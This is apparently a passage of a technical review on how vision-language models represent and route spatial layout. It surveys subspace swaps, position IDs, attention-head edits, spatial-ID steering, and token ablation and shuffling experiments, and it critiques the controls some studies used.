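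A whole-vector swap moves everything a vector contains: colour, texture, place and rank. That is why the three-squares experiment has to match red with red and blue with blue. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), swaps only the component of a vector that lies in a learned subspace:

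h ← h + R Rᵀ(h′ − h)

Here h is the original vector, h′ is the counterfactual one, and the k columns of R are perpendicular directions of length one. The part of h outside those directions stays the same. If k equals the number of entries in h, the formula replaces all of h with h′, as in an ordinary swap.

The experimenter writes down a simple causal model of the task, such as "find the reference square, move one rank to the right, report the colour". This model predicts the answer after a change to one of its variables, such as the rank. Training adjusts R so that swapping the subspace makes the network give the predicted answer, while the network's weights stay fixed. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, defines the training loss as the cross-entropy between the network's output and the predicted answer. The experimenter normally has to choose k, but a later version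 of the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it during training.

This method has worked on image patches. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained stand-alone vision encoders to classify two objects as the same or different. Each object filled either one patch or exactly four, so the researchers knew which vectors to change. In the early layers of a CLIP encoder, they found separate subspaces for colour and shape. When two objects differed only in colour, swapping in a matching colour from another picture changed the encoder's output from "different" to "same" and left the shape information intact.

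In later layers, nearly all the attention from the objects' patches went to the background, which suggests that processing had moved there. A subspace swap limited to the objects could therefore miss information in those layers, for the same reason a square-only swap does.

In full vision-language models, researchers have mostly used learned subspaces to study questions other than spatial layout, at tokens other than image tokens. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied arithmetic in Gemma 4 12B, with sums given as text or pictures. They found 22 directions, out of 3,840 dimensions, at the last prompt token. Swapping these between two sums made the model write the other sum's answer 69–86% of the time. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) reports a single direction for singular and plural in Qwen3-VL, learned from pairs of sentences.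 *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) reports a learned direction that controls whether a model answers from the picture or from prior knowledge. None of these experiments swapped a layout subspace across the image tokens.

Such an experiment could apply one shared R to every token in a strip. If R separated rank from colour, the two pictures would no longer need the same colours, and the test could extend to photographs that don't come in matched pairs. However, a shared R assumes that different tokens encode rank along the same directions. If each background token held a different part of the order, the search for R could fail even though the tokens together contained the order.

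The search can also succeed for the wrong reason, because training searches many directions for any that change the answer. Lepori and colleagues note that critics have found the method too flexible when researchers misuse it. Juan and colleagues guard against this by comparing their results with those from random subspaces of the same size. Tests on held-out colours and layouts would be equally important for the squares.

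A negative result is just as hard to interpret. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used the method to look for the carried digit in addition, in two versions of a text model. The learned subspaces took up about half of all dimensions, yet swapping them produced the exact predicted answer in only 1.6% of held-out problems for one version and 12.5% for the other. The model may not represent the carry as a separate variable, or the search may have covered the wrong layer or token.

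## How the layout reaches the words

A language backbone predicts the next word from the vector at the last position of the prompt. In the three-squares question, that position holds the word "is", so the colour of the right square has to get there from the image tokens. Researchers have traced this transfer by swapping vectors on text tokens and editing the attention heads that move information between tokens.

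### Order first, then colour

Cui and colleagues swapped only the vector at the last prompt token, one layer at a time. Suppose the original picture shows red, green and blue squares, and the question is which square is to the left of the green one. The answer is red. The counterfactual picture shows brown, gray and black squares, and the question is which square is to the right of the gray one. The answer is black. The table gives the results for Qwen2-VL-7B, whose layers are numbered 0 to 27.

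| Layer of the swap | Answer | What the swap transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | Red | Nothing that changes the answer |
| 20–22 | Blue | The target's place in the row |
| 23–27 | Black | The colour itself |

Blue is interesting because it is not the right answer to either question. In layers 20–22, the last token seems to hold something like "the third one", which the model then looks up in the original picture. The same three phases appeared in all five models and all types of picture. The middle phase spanned layers 18–21 of 28 in Qwen2-VL-2B and layers 22–25 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-8B.

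The swap could also be transferring the direction in the question, rather than a position in the picture such as "the third one." The prompts always use the middle square as the reference, so "third in the row" and "to the right of the reference" pick out the same square. Testing a row of four squares with a changing reference square would distinguish the two explanations.

### Position IDs

Assouel and colleagues had found a similar sequence in Qwen2-VL-7B in June 2025, using a task with no direction words. The picture shows six coloured shapes, the caption describes five of them, and the model has to describe the sixth.

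They first looked at the last-token vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The vectors grouped by the missing object's position in layers 19–20 and by its colour and shape in layers 23–27.

They then compared the vectors in pairs of trials. For each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair and correlated the results with two ideal patterns:

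position similarity = 1 − distance / largest distance

feature similarity = ½ (same colour + same shape)

where "same colour" and "same shape" are 1 or 0. The match with position peaked at layer 19, and the match with features peaked later.

To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers copied the output of one head at a time from another run. They used pictures of two objects, A and B, and a prompt that describes A and stops just before B. Each head's score was

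s = [z*(a*) − z*(a)] − [z(a*) − z(a)]

where z is the model's output score (logit) for a word before the swap, z* is the score after it, a is the original answer and a* is the answer the swap should produce. Two versions of the test isolate different steps:

- In one, the other picture shows A and B in each other's places. A head that carries the target's place should now send the model to A, so a* is A's colour. The heads with high scores were mostly in layers 18–21.
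- In the other, a new object C replaces B in the same place. The target's place is unchanged, so only heads that carry its features should have an effect, and a* is C's colour. These heads were mostly in layers 21–27.

Assouel and colleagues call the signal in the first group a position ID, an index for an object's place that does not depend on what the object looks like. They call the second group feature-retrieval heads. When the model is about to describe an object, these heads attend mostly to that object's image patches. The position-ID heads attend mostly to the words describing the previous object, which suggests that those words already carry a position.

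The 2026 version by Assouel and colleagues adds that earlier step and covers seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. In Qwen2-VL-7B, heads in layers 12–16 bring an object's position ID to the words that describe it, heads in layers 18–19 select the ID of the next object, and heads in layers 20–27 fetch its features.

They also tested whether the IDs encode an object's position on the canvas or its position within a group. Four 2 × 2 groups of objects occupied different corners of a 3 × 3 grid, so the central cell belonged to all four groups but had a different position in each. At the last token, the results clearly favoured position within the group for the Qwen models, and less strongly for the LLaVA models. This fits the rank-based signal that Cui and colleagues found in the backbone after erasing the encoder's order.

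### Swapping the keys

Keys determine where attention goes, so if feature-retrieval heads locate an object by its position ID, swapping the IDs in two objects' keys should make the model output the wrong object's colour.

Assouel and colleagues tested this with four objects in a 2 × 2 grid and the prompt "In this image, the color of the [shape] is". For places A and B, they averaged the difference between the keys over many pictures:

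D = mean(k_B − k_A)

They then edited the keys of the two objects and left their values alone:

K_A → K_A + D

K_B → K_B − D

Applying the edit from layer 21 onwards, where the feature-retrieval heads are, switched the answer to the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases, depending on the pair of places. The edit was far less effective in the layers before 21 or in all layers at once, possibly because editing early keys also disturbs the step where the model matches the word for a shape to that shape's patches.

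The position IDs also seem to work outside this task. In rendered scenes with two animals, edits to each of the three groups of heads succeeded more than 79% of the time in all seven models. These are best-case figures because the researchers chose the edit strength and number of heads that worked best.

In another test, they added IDs estimated from the description task to the selection heads while the models answered questions such as what color the object directly left of a reference object is. Accuracy rose in all five models that had room to improve. Because the edit supplied the target object's location, the gain shows that the two tasks encode location the same way and that selecting the right location is a weak point, but not how the models compute "left of" by themselves.

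Position IDs are also less distinct when objects share features, which is when binding errors are common. With 16 objects in a 4 × 4 grid, Qwen2-VL-7B named the missing object 79% of the time when the objects were distinct and 59% when they shared colours and shapes. Assouel and colleagues replaced the last token's vector at layer 18 with its average over pictures that had distinct objects and the same target position, which raised accuracy from 59% to 70%. Poor position IDs therefore account for about half of the drop in accuracy.

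### Why object keys work and object tokens fail

The success of the key edit is hard to reconcile with the results of the swaps between pictures. In the same model, swapping whole strips reliably changed the answer, but swapping all the information in the squares' own tokens did not.

| | Assouel and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Colour of a named shape | Colour of the square next to a named one |
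| Arrangement | 2 × 2 grid | Row or column of three |
| What changed | Keys of two objects | Whole vectors of two squares |
| Source of the change | Average difference between two places | One other picture |
| Layers | All layers from 21 on | One layer at a time |
| Result | 93–99% success | No reliable change |

The layer explains part of the difference. By layer 21, the model has mostly computed which place to look up, and only the look-up remains. A swap in an earlier layer comes before that computation is done, so the unchanged background can still supply the original order. The key edit also persists because it is reapplied at every layer, whereas after a one-off swap, later layers can add conflicting information from the background to the squares' vectors.

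The questions also require different spatial information. The model needs only a named triangle's position to find its colour, but to find the square to the right of the green one, it also needs the arrangement of the squares. The background may matter more for that arrangement.

None of this fully explains the results in layers 21–24 of Qwen2-VL-7B. The last token already holds the target's position by those layers, and strip swaps still work, so a square-only swap should behave much like a key edit. The obvious next experiment is to apply the key edit to the three-squares question, first on the squares alone and then on their strips.

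Assouel and colleagues conclude from a later version of the edit, which used twice the natural difference, that position IDs are stored locally in the keys of each object's patches. But they did not edit the background keys, so the result shows only that changing the objects' keys is enough to redirect the look-up. Background tokens could also have position IDs. If those tokens contain little colour information, attending to them would hardly affect the answer to a colour question.

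### The mirror swap

Kang and colleagues studied questions whose answer is a spatial word, such as "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?" They ran each COCO-spatial photograph and its mirror image with the same question, then replaced vectors in the original run with those from the mirrored run at one layer. They measured how much each replacement lowered the probability of the original photograph's correct answer, and divided that by the drop from mirroring the whole photograph.

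Swapping all the image tokens strongly affected the answer in early layers, and the effect faded with depth. When all the text tokens were swapped, the effect instead grew with depth. This is partly unavoidable, because the text tokens include the last one, where the answer has to end up. Swapping only the words for the two objects ("dog" and "cat") is more informative. It changed the answer only in a narrow band of middle layers, and swapping the same number of other words had much less effect.

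As a control, the researchers changed the picture's colours instead of mirroring it. The scores were mostly noise, with swings of up to 20 times the original difference. This was probably because recolouring a photograph barely changes a left-right answer, so the score's denominator is close to zero. The comparison with other words is a better control.

The causal mask prevents a word's vector from using information from later words. In the example, "dog" comes before "cat", so the vector at "dog" cannot use the word "cat". It can encode the dog's position in the image, but unless the image tokens already encode where the two animals are relative to each other, the model has to compare their positions at a later token.

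### Extracting spatial IDs

Kang and colleagues then isolated the spatial IDs on the object words:

1. Place an object in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid and store the vector of the word that names it, φ(o; i, j), at a given layer.
2. Average these vectors over the 16 cells and subtract the average. What remains is the effect of the object's place.
3. Average the remainder over many objects to get a universal spatial ID, Δ(i, j).

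The experiment used 86,400 pictures of 55 three-dimensional object models, arranged in 90 pairs and shown at four sizes on random backgrounds. In the middle layers, the IDs formed an approximate grid of 16 points when plotted along a horizontal and a vertical direction. The vector for the word "left" was nearer to the IDs for the left side, and "right" was nearer to those for the right side. IDs from a neutral question ("Is there an x or y in the image?") clustered with those from left-right questions. In some models the two directions were highly correlated, so those models may confuse horizontal and vertical position.

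The formula for splitting a patch vector into content and position suggests how an ID could reach a word. Suppose the word "dog" attends almost entirely to the patch p* that shows the dog. Attention then adds approximately W x_p* to the word's vector, where W combines the head's value and output matrices. Averaging over places removes the content, which leaves

Δ(p*) ≈ W P (ψ(p*) − mean ψ)

where P and ψ are the position terms in that formula. A spatial ID would then be a linear copy of the position code, and the good rank-3 fit from position encodings supports this.

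The derivation assumes that attention peaks on the object itself, but a layout signal spread over the background could produce the same horizontal ID. If the word attended evenly to every token in the dog's column, averaging ψ over those tokens would preserve the column coordinate. The existence of spatial IDs is therefore compatible with the strips and doesn't show which image tokens supplied the IDs.

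### Steering with spatial IDs

If a spatial ID determines where the model places an object, replacing the ID should change the answer. Kang and colleagues edited the vector x of an object word as follows:

x → x + Δ(i, j) − Δ(3 − i, j)

where columns run from 0 to 3, so the subtracted ID belongs to the mirrored place. They tried this on COCO-spatial questions in 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters, choosing the IDs most likely to reverse each answer. In the median model, the edit reversed the order of "left" and "right" (or the corresponding pair) in 64.6% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors. The caption of the paper's figure gives 64.4%.

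The edits were very large. Each ID was five times as long as the word's own vector, a strength the researchers chose after testing several. They say that subtracting the mirrored ID limits the overall length, but it lengthens the edit, because spatial IDs are deviations from an average and those for mirrored places point in roughly opposite horizontal directions. On a perfectly regular grid, the total edit for an outer column would be 7 to 9.5 times as long as the original vector, so the word's own content would be a small part of the result.

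The random vectors reversed nearly a third of the preferences, which gives some idea of how much the intervention disrupts the model. The researchers reported results for the three layers where steering with IDs worked best and used the same layers for the random vectors, which favours the IDs. The gap is still large enough to be convincing evidence that the ID directions matter. The mirror swap on object words is better evidence on whether models rely on IDs of normal size, because it uses vectors the model produced itself.

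Steering also partly worked on other words. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding object-word IDs to the object words reversed 72% of preferences, and adding them to the words "left" and "right" in the question reversed 48%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, IDs that moved an object up or down also changed answers about "in front" and "behind", so the model seems to use height in the picture as a cue for depth.

*Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) reports that steering with such directions takes effect only in layers 12–32, although they are built from evidence in earlier layers. So a place can be readable from a word well before it influences the answer.

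### Where the signal starts and what carries it later

Kang and colleagues conclude that vision-language models reason about space in their text tokens. Cui and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder is the main source of spatial information, and that the backbone takes this information directly from the image tokens. The two claims are about different stages. Information can start in the encoder, spread over the image tokens, and reach the text tokens later.

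Salazar and colleagues offer a second explanation, that the route depends on the question. At every layer of Qwen3-VL-4B, they replaced all the text tokens except the last with those from a run on another picture, so the image tokens indicated one answer and the text tokens another. The table shows how often the model's answer matched the one indicated by the text tokens.

| Question | Synthetic pictures | Photographs |
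|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0% | 3.3% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Where is the object in the picture? | 0% | 89.9% |

By this account, Kang and colleagues asked about relations, and information about relations passes through the text tokens. Salazar and colleagues class the three-squares question as recognition, for which the answer passes directly from the image tokens to the last token.

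That classification is only partly right, because although the answer is a colour, the model has to find a reference square and move one place over before it can name the colour. Position IDs suggest a mixed route, in which words carry the places and the last token then reads the colour from the image tokens. A left-right question doesn't need that second step, because its answer depends only on the places. This would explain why image tokens stop mattering after the middle layers in the mirror swap, while strip swaps work until about layer 24 in the three-squares test.

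Another result from Kang and colleagues supports the mixed route. They used pairs of pictures in which the objects stayed in place and exchanged colours. Swapping the colour words in the question changed the answer in the middle layers, but swapping the object's name had no effect in the example they show. They infer that the colour words had stored where each colour appeared.

Two studies of Qwen3-VL-4B give the best evidence that layout can originate in a model's vision encoder and later be carried by its text tokens. When Cui, Yang and colleagues mirrored the column positions in the encoder, most of the model's left-right answers matched those for a flipped picture. Salazar and colleagues found that the same model's answers about relations follow the text tokens.

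These findings come from separate experiments, but one experiment could test the whole chain. A researcher would mirror the encoder's column positions, then restore only the object words' vectors from the normal run. If the original answer came back, those vectors would be carrying the information the encoder supplied. If it didn't, other text tokens or a direct route from the image would have to be involved.

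### Attention heads for spatial questions

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention in Space*, searched more broadly for spatial attention heads. They had a language model break 1,600 questions from four spatial benchmarks into steps. Human annotators then filtered the results and labelled each step with one or more of eight functions, such as spatial perception, relational reasoning or knowledge recall. This left 1,142 questions with 3,759 steps.

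For each step the model answered correctly, they recorded every head's output at the three most important words of its answer. They trained a classifier to predict the function labels from these outputs, and scored head j for function c by

importance = mean(∂y_c/∂x_j · x_j)

where x_j is the head's output and y_c is the classifier's score for the function. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 1% of heads scored above 0.001 for spatial perception, and the same was true of relational reasoning. About 3% did for recognising objects and scenes. Ma and colleagues suggest that this scarcity contributes to the models' poor spatial reasoning.

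The classifier predicts what kind of question a step asks, though, not where anything is. A head could score highly because it responds to wording like "where" or "relative to". The evidence for these heads therefore differs in kind from the evidence for position-ID heads, which had to change the answer in a predicted way.

Ma and colleagues also scaled the outputs of the highest-scoring heads down to a thousandth of their original size. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this reduced accuracy on spatial-perception steps to 57.7%, compared with 80.0% when they scaled down an equal number of random heads. But the 80.0% matches the paper's score for the unaltered model to two decimal places, and the corresponding figures for other models match too. Either scaling down random heads had no effect on accuracy, or the control figures are mislabelled.

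On VSR, a set of true-or-false questions about spatial relations, suppressing the spatial heads lowered the same model's accuracy from 62.5% to 21.8%. A model that had lost only its spatial information should still guess about half the answers correctly. The much lower score suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, so the heads may be needed for answering in general.

Strengthening the heads raised accuracy on the four benchmarks by only 0.2 to 1.3 points across three models. Each benchmark had 200 questions, so this is at most two or three more correct answers per benchmark. Drawing boxes and masks around the objects helped more, raising InternVL3-2B from 61.4% to 71.8% on spatial perception. The researchers describe this as activating latent spatial heads, but the boxes and masks also show the model where the objects are.

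## Removing and shuffling image tokens

Taking information away from a model can show what it needs for an answer. Researchers do this to image tokens by overwriting their vectors (token ablation), stopping other tokens from attending to them (attention knockout), or changing their order (shuffling). Early experiments suggested that information about an object is mostly in and around its own tokens. Answers about how objects are arranged have proved harder to disrupt.

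### Ablating an object's tokens

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether LLaVA-1.5-7B could still recognise an object after losing its tokens. For a chosen set S of image tokens, they replaced the vectors entering the language backbone:

hᵢ ← h̄ for every token i in S

where h̄ is the average image token over 50,000 photographs. They chose an average to stay close to the vectors the model normally receives.

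The test used 4,318 COCO photographs. In each one, the object appeared once and filled about 2–4% of the picture, or 12.6 of the 576 tokens on average. The researchers kept only photographs in which the model recognised the object at first but not after they covered it with noise. Without this filter, the model could often have guessed the object from its surroundings.

The table gives the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. The model had to mention the object in a description, confirm that it was there, or name it in answer to a question like "What is on the bed?"

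| Tokens removed | Average number | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| Object and a one-token border | 33.4 | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Highest gradients | 40 | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Random | 40 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Outliers with long vectors | 3.1 | 5% | 0% | 3% |

Neo and colleagues found that removing only the object's own tokens caused a drop of 15–33%. The drop of over 70% that they highlight came from removing the border as well, which more than doubles the number of tokens removed.

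Covering the object with noise had made the model fail on all the photographs kept for the experiment, but removing the object's tokens made it fail on a third at most. The vision encoder had probably already passed information about the object to other tokens, mainly neighbouring ones. The comparison isn't exact, because a patch of noise may also confuse the model.

The random control shows that overwriting 40 tokens does little damage by itself. But random tokens are scattered, so most of them still have intact neighbours with similar information. Overwriting a compact patch of background the same shape as the object would be a stricter control.

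Schaumlöffel and colleagues ran the same kind of ablation while asking models for an object's bounding box, the coordinates of a rectangle around it. In InternVL-3.5-8B, removing the object's tokens lowered the box score from 72.6% to 11.3% and recognition from 83.3% to 33.2%. Removing 16% of all tokens at random lowered the box score only to 70.5%.

They also copied tokens from inside an object into a ring around it, in random order, and the predicted boxes grew to match. The models seem to draw the box around the object's tokens wherever they are, largely regardless of whether its parts are in the right places.

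### Relations survive the loss of an object

Liu and colleagues applied this ablation to spatial relations, using their 614 What'sUp photographs. Each question gives four options for where a target object is relative to a reference object. The model also had to give a bounding box for each object. The box score averages the success rates at three thresholds of overlap with the true box (0.5, 0.7 and 0.9).

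The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column gives relation accuracy after removing the same number of random tokens.

| Tokens removed | Share of all tokens | Box score for that object | Relation | Relation, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.5% (target), 86.6% (reference) | 96.1% | – |
| Target, without its outer edge | 2.2% | 84.6% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Target | 4.2% | 19.6% | 94.8% | 95.4% |
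| Target and a one-token border | 6.7% | 2.6% | 89.7% | 94.5% |
| Reference | 6.5% | 25.6% | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Reference and a one-token border | 10.2% | 4.3% | 92.8% | 95.1% |

Removing the target's tokens ruined its bounding box but lowered relation accuracy by only 1.3 points, or about 8 photographs. Removing random tokens lowered accuracy by about half as much. When the tokens bordering the target were also removed, relation accuracy was 4.8 points below the random control, a difference of about 29 photographs. Some of the information the model uses to answer relation questions therefore seems to lie just outside the target.

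Liu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't need precise localisation to judge a relation. The results support this, but they don't show that the model can judge a relation without the target's rough location. A box in the right place but much too large counts as a failure, even though its position would be enough to tell left from right.

The ablations also removed only one object at a time. In a photograph of two objects, you can infer much about the position of one from the position of the other. For example, if the plate is near the right edge, the mug is probably to its left. Li and colleagues got a similar result with the same model. When they erased one of two objects, the model's answer usually stayed the same.

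The replacement tokens may also reveal the object's position. A compact group of average tokens in the middle of an ordinary tabletop marks where the object was, while scattered random tokens do not. Using tokens from a photo of the empty table instead would remove this clue. Ablating both objects this way would be a much harder test.

The contrast between boxes and relations rests mainly on LLaVA-1.5-13B. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored at chance on the relation questions before any ablation, so its nearly unchanged score afterward shows little. LLaVA-1.5-13B started at 40.2%, so it had some ability to lose. Removing the reference and its border lowered its score to 36.3%, while removing random tokens lowered it to 39.1%.

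### Blocking attention to an object

Attention knockout cuts the connections to image tokens without editing the tokens' vectors. The experimenter sets the attention mask to −∞ for chosen pairs of tokens, the same value that normally hides later tokens. Blocking a connection in a few layers at a time shows in which layers the model needs it. The remaining attention weights still sum to one, so a knockout also increases attention to the tokens that aren't blocked. Comparing the result with a knockout of the same number of random tokens helps to separate this side effect from the loss of information.

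Neo and colleagues stopped the last prompt token from attending to the object and its border. Blocking this attention in a window of middle-to-late layers reduced LLaVA-1.5's performance on 100 open questions to 82% of its normal level, and blocking it in all layers reduced performance to 67%. Since the model kept most of its performance even then, information about the object presumably reached the last token through other tokens, such as the words of the question.

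Liu and colleagues also blocked attention to the object from every token after the picture, to stop information about it from passing through the question. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, of the groups of layers they blocked, layers 16–23 lowered box scores the most. Relation accuracy fell when they blocked any of several early and middle groups. Blocking all layers lowered both scores the most, and by more than blocking random tokens did. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking all layers reduced the box score to nearly zero and relation accuracy to near chance.

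So object tokens do contribute to relation answers, although overwriting one object's tokens at the input had little effect. This is probably because the overwritten tokens can take in information from earlier image tokens inside the backbone, and the text tokens can then retrieve it. A knockout blocks that information too. To test this explanation, a researcher could overwrite an object's tokens and then block them as well. If accuracy fell further, the model must have been using information those tokens had gathered inside the backbone.

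### Heads for boxes and heads for relations

Liu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that each task relies on. They took up to 50 photographs and made a copy of each with the target painted out. For each head, they copied its output from the run with the target into the run without it. They scored the result with a measure like Salazar and colleagues' restoration score, but using log-likelihoods instead of probabilities. A head that scores 1 restores all the log-likelihood lost when the target was removed.

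In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ten highest-scoring heads for boxes and the ten for relations had two in common, and the two top-fifty lists shared three. The backbone has 784 heads, so random lists would share about 0.1 heads in the top ten and three in the top fifty. Only the top-ten overlap is therefore above chance, and it is far above. The tasks seem to share a few important heads and otherwise use different ones.

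Schaumlöffel and colleagues used a similar measure in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found that boxes and object recognition shared 20 of their top 50 heads. Liu and colleagues found only 7 heads shared between boxes and relations in that model.

The tasks are still not independent. When Liu and colleagues switched off the heads most important for boxes, relation accuracy also fell sharply, more than when they switched off unimportant heads. They suggest both tasks start from the same rough grounding of the objects, which different heads then turn into coordinates or a relation.

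### Shuffling the tokens

Shuffling keeps all the vectors but assigns them to new places in the sequence:

hᵢ ← h_π(i)

where π is a random reordering of the image tokens. This destroys the link between a vector and its place in the sequence. It does not destroy the position information inside the vector, because the vision encoder has already finished its work. A token from the left of the picture still has the vector it got on the left.

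Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, shuffled the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B and tested it on four common question sets. The first four rows of the table show their results. The other rows come from Schaumlöffel and colleagues, who shuffled tokens at the same point.

| Model and task | Normal order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, general questions (VQAv2) | 78.2% | 77.4% |
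| LLaVA-1.5-7B, is an object present? (POPE) | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, questions with several steps (GQA) | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CV-Bench 2D | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, recognising objects | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, bounding boxes | 35.3% | 1.9% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, recognising objects | 83.3% | 81.2% |
| InternVL-3.5-8B, bounding boxes | 72.6% | 4.7% |

Qi and colleagues describe the model as treating a picture largely as a "bag of tokens", whose order hardly matters. They also retrained it with fewer image tokens, made by averaging. Even with a single token for the whole picture, accuracy on three of the question sets fell by at most 8.5%. They acknowledge that these sets may not require much spatial reasoning.

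The bounding-box results support that caveat. In the same LLaVA model, shuffling the image tokens left almost no correct boxes, so the backbone uses token order when it outputs coordinates. Shuffling only the tokens inside an object left LLaVA's box score unchanged but cut InternVL's nearly in half, to 37.7%, although Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe the effect as slight.

Left-right answers seem to depend on the encoder's position code more than on the order of the image tokens. Cui, Yang and colleagues reversed the left-right order of the image tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, leaving the encoder's position code intact. This changed left-right answers no more than a control that rearranged the tokens vertically. Mirroring the encoder's column positions, by contrast, had made most answers match those for a flipped picture.

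These results suggest that the encoder's vectors may be precise enough to show which of two objects is further left, while exact coordinates require each token's place in the sequence. This would fit the findings of Schaumlöffel and colleagues, whose probes could hardly recover a token's exact row and column from the encoder's last layers. No one has yet compared both tasks in the same model with the same shuffle.

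In some models and tests, accuracy on spatial relations can also depend on the order of the image tokens. Cui, Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which shuffling LLaVA-1.5's image tokens barely changed its accuracy on CV-Bench but sharply reduced it on a synthetic test set without semantic shortcuts.

### Are position cues drowned out?

Qi and colleagues explain the model's indifference to order by the length of its image vectors. In 5,000 COCO photographs with captions, image tokens had lengths between about 10 and 1,000 when they entered the backbone, while text tokens had lengths between about 0.3 and 1. Their argument runs as follows:

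1. An attention score is the product of the lengths of a query and a key and the cosine of the angle between them, divided by a constant. Rotary encoding affects only the angle.
2. Long image vectors should therefore produce very large scores and dominate the attention.
3. To keep writing fluent text, the model learns to scale these scores down.
4. Image tokens then receive little attention, so changing their positions has little effect on the output.

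The second step has a weakness. These backbones rescale each vector to a standard length before they compute queries and keys, so the original length doesn't enter the score directly. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, offer an explanation that takes the rescaling into account. Since a layer works on a rescaled copy, it adds an update of roughly the same size C to every token, long or short. The angle θ by which the update turns a vector h is then

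tan θ = C sin φ / (‖h‖ + C cos φ)

where φ is the angle between the update and the vector.

In LLaVA-1.5, they measured an average length of 40 for image tokens and 1.1 for text tokens. At those lengths, an update of length 1 at a right angle would turn a text token by about 43 degrees and an image token by only 1.4. The gap was larger in Qwen2.5-VL (57 against 0.9) and smaller in KimiVL and GLM-4.1V (about 5 against 0.8). In every model they tested, image tokens changed direction more slowly from layer to layer than text tokens did. They argue that this makes it harder for the two kinds to align, which weakens attention to the relevant part of the picture.

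Slow change could also help preserve layout. If the encoder has stored an object's position in an image token, a backbone that barely rotates the token's vector will tend to keep that information.

Qi and colleagues tested their explanation by retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B with image vectors rescaled to the length of text vectors. They built a set of 3,000 questions about pictures with two to six coloured shapes, so that knowledge of typical scenes couldn't help. Overall accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.3%. It rose by 2.1 points on average for questions about relative position and by 3.3 points for questions about absolute position ("What color is at the bottom of the image?"). If long vectors had mainly obscured spatial relations, the questions about relative position should have improved the most.

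Adding features from the encoder's intermediate layers helped more, raising overall accuracy to 64.8%. Accuracy on questions about relative position rose another 7.2 points on average. Those layers contain more detailed position information, which suggests that getting too little information from the encoder was at least as much of a problem as vector length.

Later experiments cast doubt on the claim that position cues are generally drowned out. When Cui and colleagues swapped strips of image tokens between pictures, the answer changed to the predicted colour. Cui, Yang and colleagues reversed most left-right answers by mirroring the position codes, including in Qwen2.5-VL, whose image-token vectors are especially long. Kang and colleagues also changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers by editing spatial IDs. The evidence still supports a narrower claim, that LLaVA-1.5 makes little use of the order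 of its image tokens on common question sets.

### Redundant tokens and lucky guesses

A model's answer may stay the same after image tokens are removed because other tokens hold the same information, as in the toy case where the information is copied, or because the model can guess from the question or the rest of the scene. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores those tokens when they are present.

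Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, found that some tests depend little on the full image. They deleted random image tokens before the backbone and tested models on POPE, which asks whether a given object is present. With 75% of the tokens removed, the scores of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%. Two larger models, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B, did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens removed than with none removed.

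Testing models without the picture helps to separate the possible explanations. On POPE, seven models scored 50–57% without it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The question alone is therefore nearly useless, so the remaining quarter of the tokens must have held enough information to answer. On A-OKVQA, whose questions require general knowledge, the models scored 38–51% without the picture. Guessing would give 25% on the standard version, which has four options, so some of the answers must come from language alone.

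Context can also lead a model to report an object that has been removed. Lan and colleagues took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes" and blacked out the object in the picture, before the encoder could spread any information about it. Qwen3-VL-8B still answered "yes" 94% of the time, down from 99%. When they blacked out the whole bounding box, it answered "yes" 84% of the time. The first mask fit closely and so preserved the object's outline, which may account for part of the difference. When they replaced the object with an unrelated one, LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered that the original was present in 63% of cases, and Qwen3-VL-8B did so in 34%.

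The answer alone can hide a loss of evidence. Lan and colleagues therefore also measured the decision margin,

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

which fell under all these changes, even where the model went on answering "yes". An ablation study that reports the margin can detect tokens that contribute to an answer without deciding it. For spatial questions, the same formula works with "left" and "right".

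How many image tokens a model can do without also depends on the task. In *Seeing Beyond Redundancy*, Hannan, Cooper and colleagues (2026) deleted random image tokens from pictures of 1 to 200 coloured shapes, using Molmo and Llama 3.2. The models could still report which colours and shapes were present after 99% of the tokens were deleted. But counting accuracy halved when half the tokens were deleted, and was close to zero when 75% were.

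Yet Hannan and colleagues could use probes to read the number of shapes from almost any single token in Molmo. They infer that the information is everywhere but that the model has learned to get it only from certain tokens. A simpler possible explanation is that deleting half the tokens deletes parts of many shapes, and the model counts what is left.

The probes could also read the count, the main shape and the main colour from the text tokens after the first layer. Removing image tokens in later layers may therefore do little harm because the model has already copied the information it needs into the text tokens. This also complicates tests that remove all the image tokens while a model is writing out its reasoning.

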